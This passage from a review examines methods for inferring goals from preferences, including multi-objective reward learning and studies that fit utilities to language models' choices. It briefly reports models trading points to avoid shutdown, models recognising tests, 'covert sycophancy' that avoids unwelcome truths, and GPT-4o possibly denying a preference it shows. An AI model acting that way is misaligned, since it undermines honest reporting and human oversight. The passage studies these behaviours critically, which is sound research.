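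Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, recall that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted that preferences are always complete. In 1962 Robert Aumann argued that being unable to choose can be perfectly rational, and that it is the forced decision that conflicts with rationality. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed what remains of expected utility theory without completeness. A set U of utility functions takes the place of the single function, and the agent ranks gamble p at least as high as gamble q exactly when all the functions agree:

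$$p \succsim q \iff \mathbb{E}_p[u]\ge \mathbb{E}_q[u]\ \text{ for every } u\in U$$

Suppose an agent that writes reports accepts any weighting that puts between 40% and 60% on accuracy and the rest on speed. Report A scores 4 for accuracy and 1 for speed, report B scores 3 for both, and report C scores 1 for accuracy and 4 for speed.

| Report | 40% accuracy, 60% speed | 60% accuracy, 40% speed |
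|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The agent ranks B above the other two but can't rank A against C. The two columns are enough to represent its preferences, because any weight in between gives scores that lie between theirs. Yet neither column is one of the agent's goals, since each mixes accuracy and speed. Even a complete record of which options an agent can and can't rank may therefore give us a set of utility functions but not its goals.

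Suppose the agent has to choose and tosses a coin whenever it can't rank two reports. It picks A over C half the time, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives A and C the same reward. The observer then offers an improved version of A that scores (4, 1.5). The agent always picks the improved version over A, but it still tosses a coin between the improved version and C, because the improved version scores 2.5 to C's 2.8 with one set of weights and 3.0 to C's 2.2 with the other. A single reward can't match all these choices, because it would have to make A and the improved version each equal to C, and therefore equal to each other.

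An observer can use small improvements to distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones, even if the agent cannot say that it is undecided. This works only if the agent's forced choices vary. If the agent always chose the faster of two incomparable options, these comparisons would not show that the options were incomparable.

Drago and colleagues note that researchers usually blame such cases on the rater's irrationality and discard them. The discarded pairs may reveal the most about how the rater's goals conflict.

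### Allowing four answers

Drago and colleagues instead let the judge give any of four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The model covers only incomparability that comes from conflicts between goals, though a judge might also call two options incomparable because the question is unclear or she lacks information.

Their model, the multi-objective Bradley–Terry model, starts from the differences δ₁, …, δ_d, where δᵢ is how much better the first option is on goal i. Each answer gets a score:

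$$h_{\succ}=\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i,\qquad h_{\prec}=-\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i,\qquad h_{\approx}=\alpha,\qquad h_{\parallel}=\gamma\sqrt{\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2}+\beta$$

The four scores are for the answers "first better", "second better", "equally good" and "incomparable", and δ̄ is the average difference. α and β measure how readily the judge gives the last two answers, and γ measures how sensitive she is to conflict. The probability of each answer is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. With one goal and only the first two answers allowed, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

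The table shows the probabilities for two goals when α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5.

| Differences on the two goals | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 84% | 0.2% | 11% | 4% |
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 3 and −3 | 8% | 8% | 21% | 64% |

An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would treat the last two rows alike if it added up the goals, because both sums are zero.

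The richer answers make fitting harder. Fitting means minimising a loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability of each recorded answer. In the ordinary model, this loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the difference in utility, so a program that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest point.

Suppose a judge has called two options incomparable. Differences of 3 and −3 give that answer a loss of −ln 0.64 = 0.45, and so do differences of −3 and 3. Halfway between them, at 0 and 0, the loss is −ln 0.17, or about 1.74. A convex loss could not be higher than 0.45 at the midpoint, so this loss is not convex. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more goals, no model of the four answers can have a convex loss if it also gives the natural answer in the extreme cases.

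As a result, a program may get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best fit. The error bound they prove for this case includes a term that doesn't shrink with more data and grows with the share of "incomparable" answers. They also describe an efficient way to find the best fit for two goals, but leave the problem open for three.

### What the four answers identify

Drago and colleagues prove that a judge's answers can determine the sum of the goals' utilities for every option. The answers determine much less about the separate goals. The proof assumes that the observer has unlimited answers from a judge who follows the model exactly, and that each goal's utility is a weighted sum of features the observer knows, such as length and number of errors. The comparisons must also be varied enough, which with 10 features means at least 55 different combinations of feature differences.

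The observer can't distinguish a sharp conflict between goals from a mild one to which the judge is very sensitive. Suppose the judge's utilities for report A are 4 for accuracy and 1 for speed, which average 2.5. If we move each report's two utilities halfway to their average, A's become 3.25 and 1.75. Doubling γ then leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. But the first utility is now 75% accuracy and 25% speed, so an observer who called it "accuracy" would be wrong.

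With two goals, the only other ambiguity is which comes first, but with three or more there are infinitely many other possibilities, even if γ is known. For example, we could replace each accuracy, speed and brevity score of the earlier reports E, F and G with twice that report's average score minus the original.

| Report | True utilities | Alternative utilities |
|---|---|---|
| E | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
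| F | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 1, 3 |
| G | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |

The sums and the sizes of the conflicts are unchanged, so every answer has the same probability as before. But the first alternative utility equals two thirds of speed plus two thirds of brevity minus one third of accuracy. An observer who took it for one of the judge's goals would conclude that making a report more accurate makes it worse for that goal.

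The ambiguity matters less to someone who only wants a good policy. Drago and colleagues prove that any policy maximising the equally weighted sum of the learned rewards also maximises the equally weighted sum of the true ones. With two goals, every policy that is best for some weighting of the learned rewards is also best for some weighting of the true rewards.

With three goals, the guarantee weakens as the weights become less equal. In the worst case, another policy might do better on all three true goals at once, but by no more than a quarter of the widest range any goal can have. Searching weightings of the learned rewards may also miss some good compromises. As with potential shaping, the learned rewards can be good enough to act on without revealing the goals.

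These results assume that the observer knows the number of goals. Someone trying to discover an AI system's goals can't assume this, though Drago and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable because an engineer usually knows which criteria matter, such as speed and safety for a car. Finding the smallest number of utilities that reproduces a given set of preferences and incomparabilities is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for all large cases. Drago and colleagues also suspect that four answers can't identify more than a few goals in any model. In their model, with four or more goals, "incomparable" is sometimes the more likely answer even when one option is better on every goal.

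### A separate reward for each teacher

If developers can sort the judgements before fitting, they can learn several rewards directly. In *LEMUR* (2026), Adikari, Peng and colleagues try this with four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, hopping on one leg, running like a cheetah and closing a drawer with a robot arm. Their teachers are programs that judge short stretches of behaviour by weighting the task's true rewards. In the hopping task, for example, one teacher puts 80% of the weight on speed, 10% on height and 10% on saving energy, while the other uses 30%, 50% and 20%.

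LEMUR fits a separate reward model to each teacher's judgements and trains six policies on different mixtures of the learned rewards. Adikari and colleagues evaluate the policies using the true rewards, which LEMUR has no access to. They compare LEMUR with a "naive" agent trained on one reward fitted to everyone's judgements, and a "utilitarian" agent trained on the average of separately learned rewards. They also compare it with PbMORL, an existing method that pools the judgements but keeps several reward components and trains six policies.

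The naive and utilitarian agents made almost no progress. Adikari and colleagues conclude that combining conflicting rewards into one number harms performance, but this can't be the whole explanation. In the running task, one teacher weights speed and energy 60 to 40 and the other 40 to 60, so their average of 50 to 50 is a reasonable reward, close to what either teacher wants.

The scoring also favoured LEMUR. For each teacher, LEMUR's result was the best recent return from any of its six policies, so the results for the two teachers could come from different policies. The naive and utilitarian agents had only one policy each. LEMUR's policies also learned from one another's experience, and switching off this sharing reduced LEMUR's performance more than any other change in the same test.

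PbMORL is a fairer comparison because it also has six policies. The table shows the rank correlation, over individual steps, between each method's learned rewards and the teachers' true rewards. A correlation of 1 means that both rank the steps in the same order.

| Task | LEMUR, separate judgements | PbMORL, pooled judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Hopping | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Running | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Closing a drawer | 0.52 | 0.23 |

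Keeping the judgements separate helped a lot in two tasks and hardly at all in the third. Adikari and colleagues say the teachers conflict most in the hopping and drawer tasks. But their weights are the same in the drawer and running tasks, so the weights alone can't explain the difference.

LEMUR's advantage in the learned rewards didn't always lead to better behaviour. On a standard measure of how good and how varied a set of policies is, it clearly beat PbMORL only at hopping. In the running task, however, LEMUR's best single compromise between the teachers scored 4,886 against PbMORL's 3,313, on a measure that gives the worse-served teacher two thirds of the weight.

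LEMUR also gets information that an observer of one agent would lack. Each judgement is labelled with the teacher who gave it and the weights used, which the researchers vary slightly from question to question for each teacher. Comparisons under different weights constrain different combinations of the reward components, much as watching an agent in several environments does.

Adikari and colleagues show that LEMUR can work without the weights, although it still had the teachers' identities. In the running task it still found good compromises, but its results were somewhat worse and varied more. A single teacher can also combine several goals. In the hopping task, each teacher's preferences depend on speed, height and energy, and LEMUR needs only the teacher's overall utility.

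The researchers also ran a small test in which two of them acted as the human teachers and made 200 judgements each. One preferred fast running and the other preferred calm, low-effort movement. The researchers report that one of the policies LEMUR learned balanced the two preferences. Because both teachers knew the system well, the researchers present this only as a demonstration that the method can work with human feedback.

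### Components from ordinary comparisons

Most comparison data for language models do not record each rater's goal. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, try to extract several rewards from 550,000 such comparisons, some made by people and some by a language model.

An existing model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, φ, and a standard reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. For each comparison, Luo and colleagues subtract the rejected answer's list from the chosen answer's list to get a difference, z. They then apply principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most, to these differences. Each direction supplies the weights for a separate reward. If the lists have 2,048 numbers, there are 2,048 directions, all at right angles to one another.

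They tested the 100 components with the most variation on examples where one answer is better in a particular respect, such as humour. These are some of their results for a small reward model with two billion parameters:

| Test | One trained reward | Best of 100 components |
|---|---|---|
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% |
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% |
| Narrative quality | 66.2% | 82.5% |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% |
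| Safety | 75.9% | 74.5% |

Picking the best of 100 components after seeing the test results inflates the scores in the right-hand column. Some of these tests have little more than 80 examples, and if 100 components guessed at random on one of them, the best would typically get about 64% right. The scores for humour and user-friendliness are well above that, so the components contain information that the single reward lost. With a larger reward model, the single reward did better and the gains from using components were mostly smaller.

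The components don't correspond neatly to goals, although the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes them as "interpretable". One component did best on both humour and user-friendliness, and another did best on both narrative quality and creative language. The components are also at right angles only because the mathematics requires it, and people's goals may not be unrelated in this way.

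A more basic problem is that the analysis hardly uses the raters' choices. It relies on the matrix

$$\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$$

and reversing the sign of z leaves this matrix unchanged. With the same lists of numbers, Luo and colleagues would therefore have found exactly the same components if every rater had picked the other answer. The components show mainly how the answers in the dataset differ. Raters' preferences enter through the model that supplies the lists, if it is a reward model, and again when Luo and colleagues use a few of a new user's choices to decide how much each component should count. A component that detects humour is thus evidence that some answers were funnier than others. It isn't evidence that the raters wanted to be amused.

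*MiCRo* (2025) uses the choices more directly. It trains several rewards on top of a fixed reward model, treats the judgements as a mixture of preferences that follow different rewards, and lets the mixture depend on the context. This is close to the idea of hidden context, and the context can help indicate which reward applies. But researchers still have to interpret the learned rewards, and a reward that predicts one cluster of judgements may itself combine several goals.

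Luo and colleagues' final reward for each user is again a single number per answer, so it can't represent a cycle like the one among reports E, F and G, where each beats the next on two of three goals. If a judge always chooses this way, the Bradley–Terry model fits her choices best by giving all three reports the same reward, so it predicts that she is equally likely to choose either report in any pair. General preference models, which Adikari and colleagues mention as a separate line of research, can represent cycles because they score pairs of options. For example, such a model can place the three reports at equal distances around a circle, with each beating the next one clockwise. Adikari and colleagues regard cycles as a different problem from having several goals, though the two can occur together, as they do here. A report's position on the circle predicts which reports it will beat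 but doesn't show that accuracy, speed and brevity are the reasons.

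## What utilities fitted to language models' choices predict

Several research teams have fitted utilities to language models' choices, and one concludes that the models are acquiring goals of their own. A good fit is not enough to establish this. If a utility function predicts further choices of the same kind, the model has a stable disposition to choose that way. But if the model has the goals its utilities suggest, it should also pursue them when nobody is asking it to compare two options.

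### A ranking of 500 outcomes

*Utility Engineering*, by Mantas Mazeika and nine colleagues, makes the boldest claims. The study fitted utilities to the forced choices of 23 models. Each question offered two outcomes as options A and B, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. The researchers asked each model about 8,965 of these pairs, 20 times per pair, with ten in each order. They then fitted a mean utility and a standard deviation to each outcome, as in distributional preference learning, and tested the fit on other pairs.

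For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of the test choices. Utilities fitted to a program that answers at random predicted 50.3%. Accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76, and cycles became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected if a coin toss settled each pair.

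These results show that the answers are not random. GPT-4o and its smaller version also ranked outcomes much the same way across seven languages, across different wordings of the question, and when the question appeared in the middle of long records of software work. The models therefore have stable tendencies in how they answer such questions.

The researchers go further and conclude that AIs "are acquiring their own goals and values". They contrast this with the view that AI preferences are random and meaningless, but a model could also give orderly answers because it had learned how a thoughtful assistant would answer, and larger models would presumably do this more consistently. The researchers found that different models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable, and suspect overlapping training data is one cause.

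Their own study also suggests that one model can produce several orderly rankings. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, judge policy proposals as various American politicians would, and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, which would be very unlikely if the answers were noise. The correlation between Sanders and Donald Trump was 0.13. The model presumably doesn't have the goals of all these politicians, so an orderly ranking can belong to a role that the model plays, and the helpful assistant may also be such a role.

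The researchers also trained linear probes on three Llama models. A linear probe is a simple program that estimates a quantity from a network's internal activity, in this case the utility of each outcome. The probes did little better than chance on a model with one billion parameters, but on one with 70 billion they came close to the accuracy of the fitted utilities. The larger model therefore contains the information needed to rank the outcomes. It would need the same information to predict how a person would rank them, so the probes don't show that the ranking guides anything else the model does.

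In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting in a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The preferences thus carry over from choices between two given options to answers in the model's own words. But in both cases the model is only answering questions about its preferences, and its answers have no real consequences.

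The researchers also point out that the models may have different beliefs about the current state of the world. A model that thinks doctors can already cure cancer might assign a low utility to the news that they can. As with the wasabi, the observer can't infer the preference from the choice without knowing the belief.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Models asked to choose between objects don't receive the ones they pick, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave choices consequences by requiring each model to carry out the task it had chosen. They tested 20 models from ten developers.

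In one experiment, a model chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Three of the tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and three were creative, such as inventing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks with the same length of output were compared, most models were more likely to choose the shorter version of the tedious ones. The difference was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason step by step before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the second correlation could be chance with so few models.

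The comparison with creative tasks shows that the models are not simply saving effort on every long task. Wang and colleagues call the preference for shorter lists "tedium aversion", which suggests that the models avoid long lists because they are tedious. But a model that only wanted to avoid errors would also choose the shorter list. Converting 160 numbers gives it 160 chances to make a mistake, while a metaphor can hardly be wrong. To tell these aims apart, one could give the model a program that checks its conversions and see whether it still prefers the short list.

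In a second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, with most of the questions taken from Quora. Wang and colleagues report the preferences on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The gap between a model's most and least preferred categories of question was typically over 600 points, so it would choose the most preferred about 97% of the time. The models preferred explaining concepts and tended to avoid giving ethical judgements or recommending products. Their rankings of the categories were similar, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models.

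More capable models again produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the frequency of cycles. But many models also tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second. The most extreme case was in a third experiment, where the models chose between work tasks from different industries. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first task by odds of 257 to 1, so the content of the tasks can have made very little difference to its choices.

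A bias like this produces cycles on its own. A model that always picks the first option will choose x over y, y over z and z over x if each pair happens to be shown in that order. An agent with several goals can also choose in cycles, but its cycles would remain if the options were reordered.

When Wang and colleagues left out the models with strong position biases, the correlation weakened slightly to −0.60 for questions and to −0.25 for work tasks, which is indistinguishable from chance with 13 models. They regard the figures for all models as more representative, since cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. That is a fair answer if we want to know whether a single utility function could have produced the choices, but it doesn't show whether more capable models have better-ordered preferences, because a weaker position bias in those models would produce the same trend.

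*Utility Engineering* interprets position bias differently, as a way to express indifference when "neither" isn't an allowed answer. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money when the sum rose to $10,000 and the car when the sum fell to $1,000. Counting such cases as ties also made the fitted utilities more accurate for many models.

This reading is plausible for GPT-4o, but the money and the car could be incomparable rather than equally good. If the model still answered "A" in either order when the sum rose to $3,500 or $5,000, the two options would not be tied.

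### Breaking a preference into features

A ranking of questions doesn't show which features make a model choose one over another. To investigate this, Wang and colleagues had the models label 514 questions on 15 features, such as how well written the question is and whether the asker would find an honest answer unwelcome. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model in which a question's score is the sum of its features' scores. The table shows some results across all models. The last column converts each score into the chance that a model would choose a question with the feature over an otherwise identical question without it.

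| Feature | Score | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |
| Honest answer unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| High risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| Very helpful answer possible | +204 | 76% |

This utility function is additive, and its predictions can be tested. A question that allows a very helpful but unwelcome answer should score 204 − 310 = −106, which gives it a 35% chance of being chosen over a question with neither feature. If models avoided unwelcome truths only when telling them did no good, the real chance would be much higher. The two features would then interact, which a sum of separate scores can't represent.

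The scores are also hard to interpret because features tend to occur together. If questions had unwelcome answers exactly when they were about the asker's private life, the choices would determine only the total of the two features' scores. Scores of −310 and 0 would fit as well as 0 and −310, and a fit that penalises large scores would give each feature −155. Real features overlap only partly, so the data favour one way of dividing the total, but only because of the few questions where one feature occurs without the other.

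Wang and colleagues dropped features that overlapped strongly and wrote 260 questions to fill gaps in the coverage of the features. However, they apparently used none of those questions in the comparisons. Their description of the data lists 494 questions from Quora and 20 that they made for a different purpose, which add up to the full 514.

The 20 others show how a feature that nobody labelled could affect the models' choices. Wang and colleagues let the models write whatever they wanted, then had Llama 3.3 70B invent questions that would call for such texts, which they call "leisure" questions. Nearly every model preferred these to all the human-written questions from Quora. The models may prefer the leisure questions for the freedom to write about abstract subjects. But the leisure questions are also the only ones that a language model wrote, and other language models may prefer them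 for that reason. To separate these explanations, people would have to write questions on the same subjects.

The main analysis used each model's own labels, which is sensible because a choice depends on what the chooser takes the options to be. Scores based on these labels had a correlation of 0.64 with scores based on the majority's labels. The models' aversion to unwelcome truths was stronger with their own labels, which Wang and colleagues count as support for their interpretation. But the labels may not be independent of the preferences, since the same feature of a question might lead a model both to avoid it and to describe it as awkward.

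Even if the features were perfectly independent, their scores wouldn't identify the model's goal. Wang and colleagues call the aversion to unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy", on the theory that training taught models to please people and that they now do so by keeping quiet. A model might also avoid these questions because it expects the asker to ignore the answer, or because it aims to spare people's feelings. A feature with a large score may be a means to something that isn't on the list, as accuracy was for the agent that valued it only because it makes reports usable. The experiment also let the models choose a different question, an option they usually lack in a chat because the user asks only one.

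### The costs behind clinical decisions

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) deal with beliefs more directly. They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, they asked how likely the illness was. They then estimated the penalties for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral that best explained the decisions, given those beliefs.

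Suppose a false positive costs 1, a false negative 4 and a deferral 0.5. The table shows the expected cost of each decision.

| Probability of illness | Diagnose it | Rule it out | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

A model with these costs rules the illness out when it puts the probability below 12.5%, diagnoses it above 50% and defers in between. Deferring therefore fits these costs at a probability of 30% but not at 60%. Yamin and colleagues checked that their results did not depend on the exact probabilities. Changing them by about 10% moved the typical cost ratio by no more than 2.5%.

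Yamin and colleagues also asked each model what costs it would use. The next table shows how many of a model's decisions are the best ones under its beliefs and a given set of costs. For the last two columns, they added a probability of illness to the prompt and fitted the costs again.

| Model | Costs the model reports | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted, with its own estimate in the prompt | Fitted, with the true probability in the prompt |
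|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

The costs that the models report predict their decisions poorly. Those reported by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched fewer than a third of its decisions, which is worse than guessing at random among the three options. All the models exaggerated how much worse they treat a false negative than a false positive. Asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general didn't help much.

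The table makes the fitted costs look somewhat better than they are, because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions used to compute the score. A high score can also be uninformative if a model nearly always defers, as the models did in some of the tasks. A model that deferred on every patient would match perfectly with a deferral cost of zero, but its decisions would provide hardly any evidence of how it weighs the two kinds of error.

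The third and fourth columns of figures raise a bigger problem for treating the costs as goals. Putting a model's own estimate in the prompt gave it no new information about the patient, yet the model became readier to decide, and the fitted cost of deferring rose. If the costs were a settled view of how bad each error is, showing the model its own estimate should not change them. Perhaps the model's goals change when a number is in front of it, as William's did when there was chocolate in the bowl. Or perhaps the model uses its estimate poorly unless the estimate is in the prompt, and the fitted costs wrongly represent this weakness as a preference.

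Yamin and colleagues also used the fitted costs to predict what would happen after a change, which is a harder test. In one version, they told the models which costs to use and predicted how much better the decisions would become if a model swapped its old costs for the new ones and kept its beliefs. These predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. Refitting the costs after the instruction raised the correlation to 0.91, but that requires seeing the new decisions first.

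In the other version, Yamin and colleagues told the models the true probability of illness. If beliefs and costs were separate parts of the decision, only the beliefs should have changed. Predictions based on that assumption had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement, so they tended to be higher where the improvement was smaller. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers allowed the costs to change too.

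The fitted costs are therefore a fair summary of what a model does with one kind of prompt, and they support some predictions about other prompts. But they don't show why the model has those costs. A model that aims to protect patients and one that aims to avoid blame could defer in the same cases.

### Preferences as incentives

Some of the most alarming results in *Utility Engineering* concern human lives. The researchers fitted the curve

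$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

to the utility of saving N lives in each country, with separate values of a and b for each country. By comparing the curves, they calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the same model may deny any such preference if someone asks directly.

If GPT-4o's ranking is a goal, it should make the model try harder when Japanese lives are at stake. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this idea on seven other models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices in four areas: saving people of different religions, people of different countries, and animals of different species, and choosing between political policies. The fits predicted 94.4% of test choices on average and never less than 88.9%, so the preferences were very orderly.

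The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For each task, a model wrote two texts, one for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better in each of the 8,400 pairs, without knowing what was at stake.

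Zhou and Ackerman also compared prompts that differed in other ways, to check whether the models could write better texts at all and whether the judges would notice.

| First version | Second version | First version wins | Clear wins for the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Strong appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
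| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% | – |

The last column counts combinations of a model and a task. The preferred outcome made no detectable difference in any of them. There was still no detectable difference when the gap in utility between the two outcomes was bigger, or when the models were allowed to reason before writing an essay. The prospect of saving 1,000 human lives did not lead the models to write better texts than a competition with nothing at stake.

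The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they did not ignore the consequences altogether, since they wrote worse texts when the sponsor would fund something harmful. This comparison isn't quite clean, because the version without a harmful outcome also had no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman also chose outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to resist, and a trained reaction to harmful content might alone explain the drop in quality.

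Another objection is that an appeal to do well is an instruction, which a model that aims to follow instructions would respond to whatever else it cares about, while an outcome only gives the model a reason to write well. The appeal made the incident reports 66 words longer on average, and the judges tended to favour longer texts. Even if this objection is right, the models didn't write better texts when doing so would bring about outcomes they ranked highly, and a model with those outcomes as goals would have a reason to do so if it could.

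Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the methods for eliciting utilities are not finding desires of the kind that motivate animals. The evidence supports this conclusion for the models, tasks and preferences they tested. They did not test the most advanced models because of the cost, and they accept that preferences they did not measure might motivate a model. They tested how well the models wrote, but a preference that has no effect on effort could still affect which of two actions a model takes.

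### Where preferences carry over

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), by Katarina Slama and colleagues, also suggests that the distinction between effort and choice matters. According to Zhou and Ackerman, the study found that models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Recommending a charity or refusing a request is a choice between options, much like answering the questions used to fit the utilities. These preferences could matter in practice because many people ask chatbots for advice.

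A model's preferences don't always carry over even from one set of choices to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* tests whether utilities fitted only to models' questionnaire answers predict how they play economic games. The researchers looked at the last round of each game, when there are no later rounds to plan for, so a difference in foresight can't explain a failed prediction. They predicted the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the inequality between them and the effect on the environment. Predictions of the model's own payoff were the most consistently wrong. For the partner's payoff and the environment, the size of the error depended on the game and the model.

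Wang and colleagues also looked at what models do when they aren't given options. When the 20 models could write about anything, 336 of their 400 essays were "contemplative" in tone, and memory and attention were the most common themes. When the same models had "free time" with a computer terminal and web access, the similarity in their behavior largely disappeared. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. If contemplation were a goal these models had in every situation, they would probably have shown more of it in their free time.

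Recent models often recognise when someone is testing them, so a preference measured in a test might not appear elsewhere. Wang and colleagues think this matters less for their experiments than for most, because the models have to do the work they choose and there is no obvious right answer. This is a good reply to the worry that models pick the answer that makes them look good, but it doesn't show that the models would pick the same tasks in ordinary use.

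(Ford and colleagues, in a study from August 2026, tested how well language models judge a person's preferences. Their results don't bear on what the models themselves prefer.)

There is therefore strong evidence that models have stable dispositions within one kind of task, but only patchy evidence that these dispositions carry over to other tasks. Language models can still have goals. A coding agent that keeps working until its tests pass plainly has one, but its user gave it that goal, which probably has little to do with whether the agent prefers a kayak or a car.

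### Trade-offs, means and ends

If some of these preferences are goals, we would still want to know how they relate to one another. A few experiments look for such relations.

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) studies trade-offs. As Wang and colleagues describe it, a model plays a game in which it tries to earn points, but earning the maximum brings a penalty, such as being shut down. A model that stops just short of the maximum gives up some points to avoid the penalty, so its choices could show how it weighs the two. They could not show whether it avoids being shut down because it values its own survival or only because it expects to earn no more points afterwards. Wang and colleagues also count the model's answers as stated preferences, since nobody actually shuts it down.

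The way a model discounts the future can be consistent with either one goal or several. *Utility Engineering* offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. A hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then more slowly, fitted GPT-4o's choices better than one that falls by the same percentage every month. An agent with two goals can produce a similar shape. Suppose a reward keeps 50% of its value each period under one goal and 90% under the other, and both goals count equally. The reward then loses 30% of its value in the first period but only 24% of the rest in the second, because the goal with the steeper discount makes up less of the remaining value. But a single goal discounted hyperbolically would give the same curve. So would a model that had learned to answer as people do, since people also discount hyperbolically.

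The same study directly tests whether a model values means for the ends they lead to, using 20 short scenarios with two possible starting points and two possible endings. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and he either gets promoted or burns out and leaves the company. His chance of promotion is 70% if he works hard and 20% if he doesn't. If promotion has a utility of 1 and burning out has a utility of 0, a model that values hard work only for its results should give working hard a utility of 0.7 and not working hard a utility of 0.2.

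The researchers measured how far each model's utilities for the four states departed from the best-fitting pattern of this kind. This error tended to be smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.56 between it and MMLU scores. When they substituted unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the errors were much larger and did not shrink as capability rose. They take this as evidence that models value some outcomes as means to others.

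Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to identifying a goal structure, and its result fits a model that values hard work as a means to promotion. But a model would also rank working hard above not working if it valued diligence for its own sake, or if it had only learned that people approve of diligence and of promotions. In the second case, even the gaps between its utilities might be about right, because people tend to approve of what usually turns out well. To separate these possibilities, one could tell the model that the promotion has already gone to someone else and ask it to compare the two starting points again. If it values hard work only as a means to promotion, it should no longer prefer that Bob work hard.

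## Tests on systems whose goals are known

Suppose a method for inferring goals concludes that a language model values hard work only as a means to promotion. Nobody can check this conclusion, because nobody knows what the model's goals are. Accurate predictions of the model's choices don't confirm it either. For example, the agent that only wants usable reports makes the same choices between reports as the one that values accuracy and speed for their own sake.

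A better test is to apply the method to a system whose goal the researchers already know. Researchers usually get such a system by training it on a known reward, but Levine notes that agents trained by reinforcement learning often do not adopt the training reward as their goal, especially when conditions change after training. Suppose developers reward a robot for reaching its charger, and the charger always stands in the north corner during training. The robot may learn to seek the charger or to seek the north corner, and the developers can't tell which until someone moves the charger. If a method reports that the robot seeks the north corner, it may have identified the robot's goal correctly even though its answer differs from the training reward.

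### Recovering a known reward

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to two small language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained both models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Then they fitted a new reward that scores non-toxic outputs from the trained model above toxic outputs from the original one.

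Joselowitz and colleagues tested the recovered rewards on 500 sentences, half of them toxic. The reward recovered from the smaller model classified 84.15% correctly, and the one from the larger model 88.52%. The researchers conclude that their method captures the training reward, but these figures measure agreement with the sentences' labels, not with the training reward. The recovered rewards matched the labels slightly better than the training reward did. A perfect copy would have made the same mistakes as the training reward, so the higher accuracy is evidence that the copies were imperfect.

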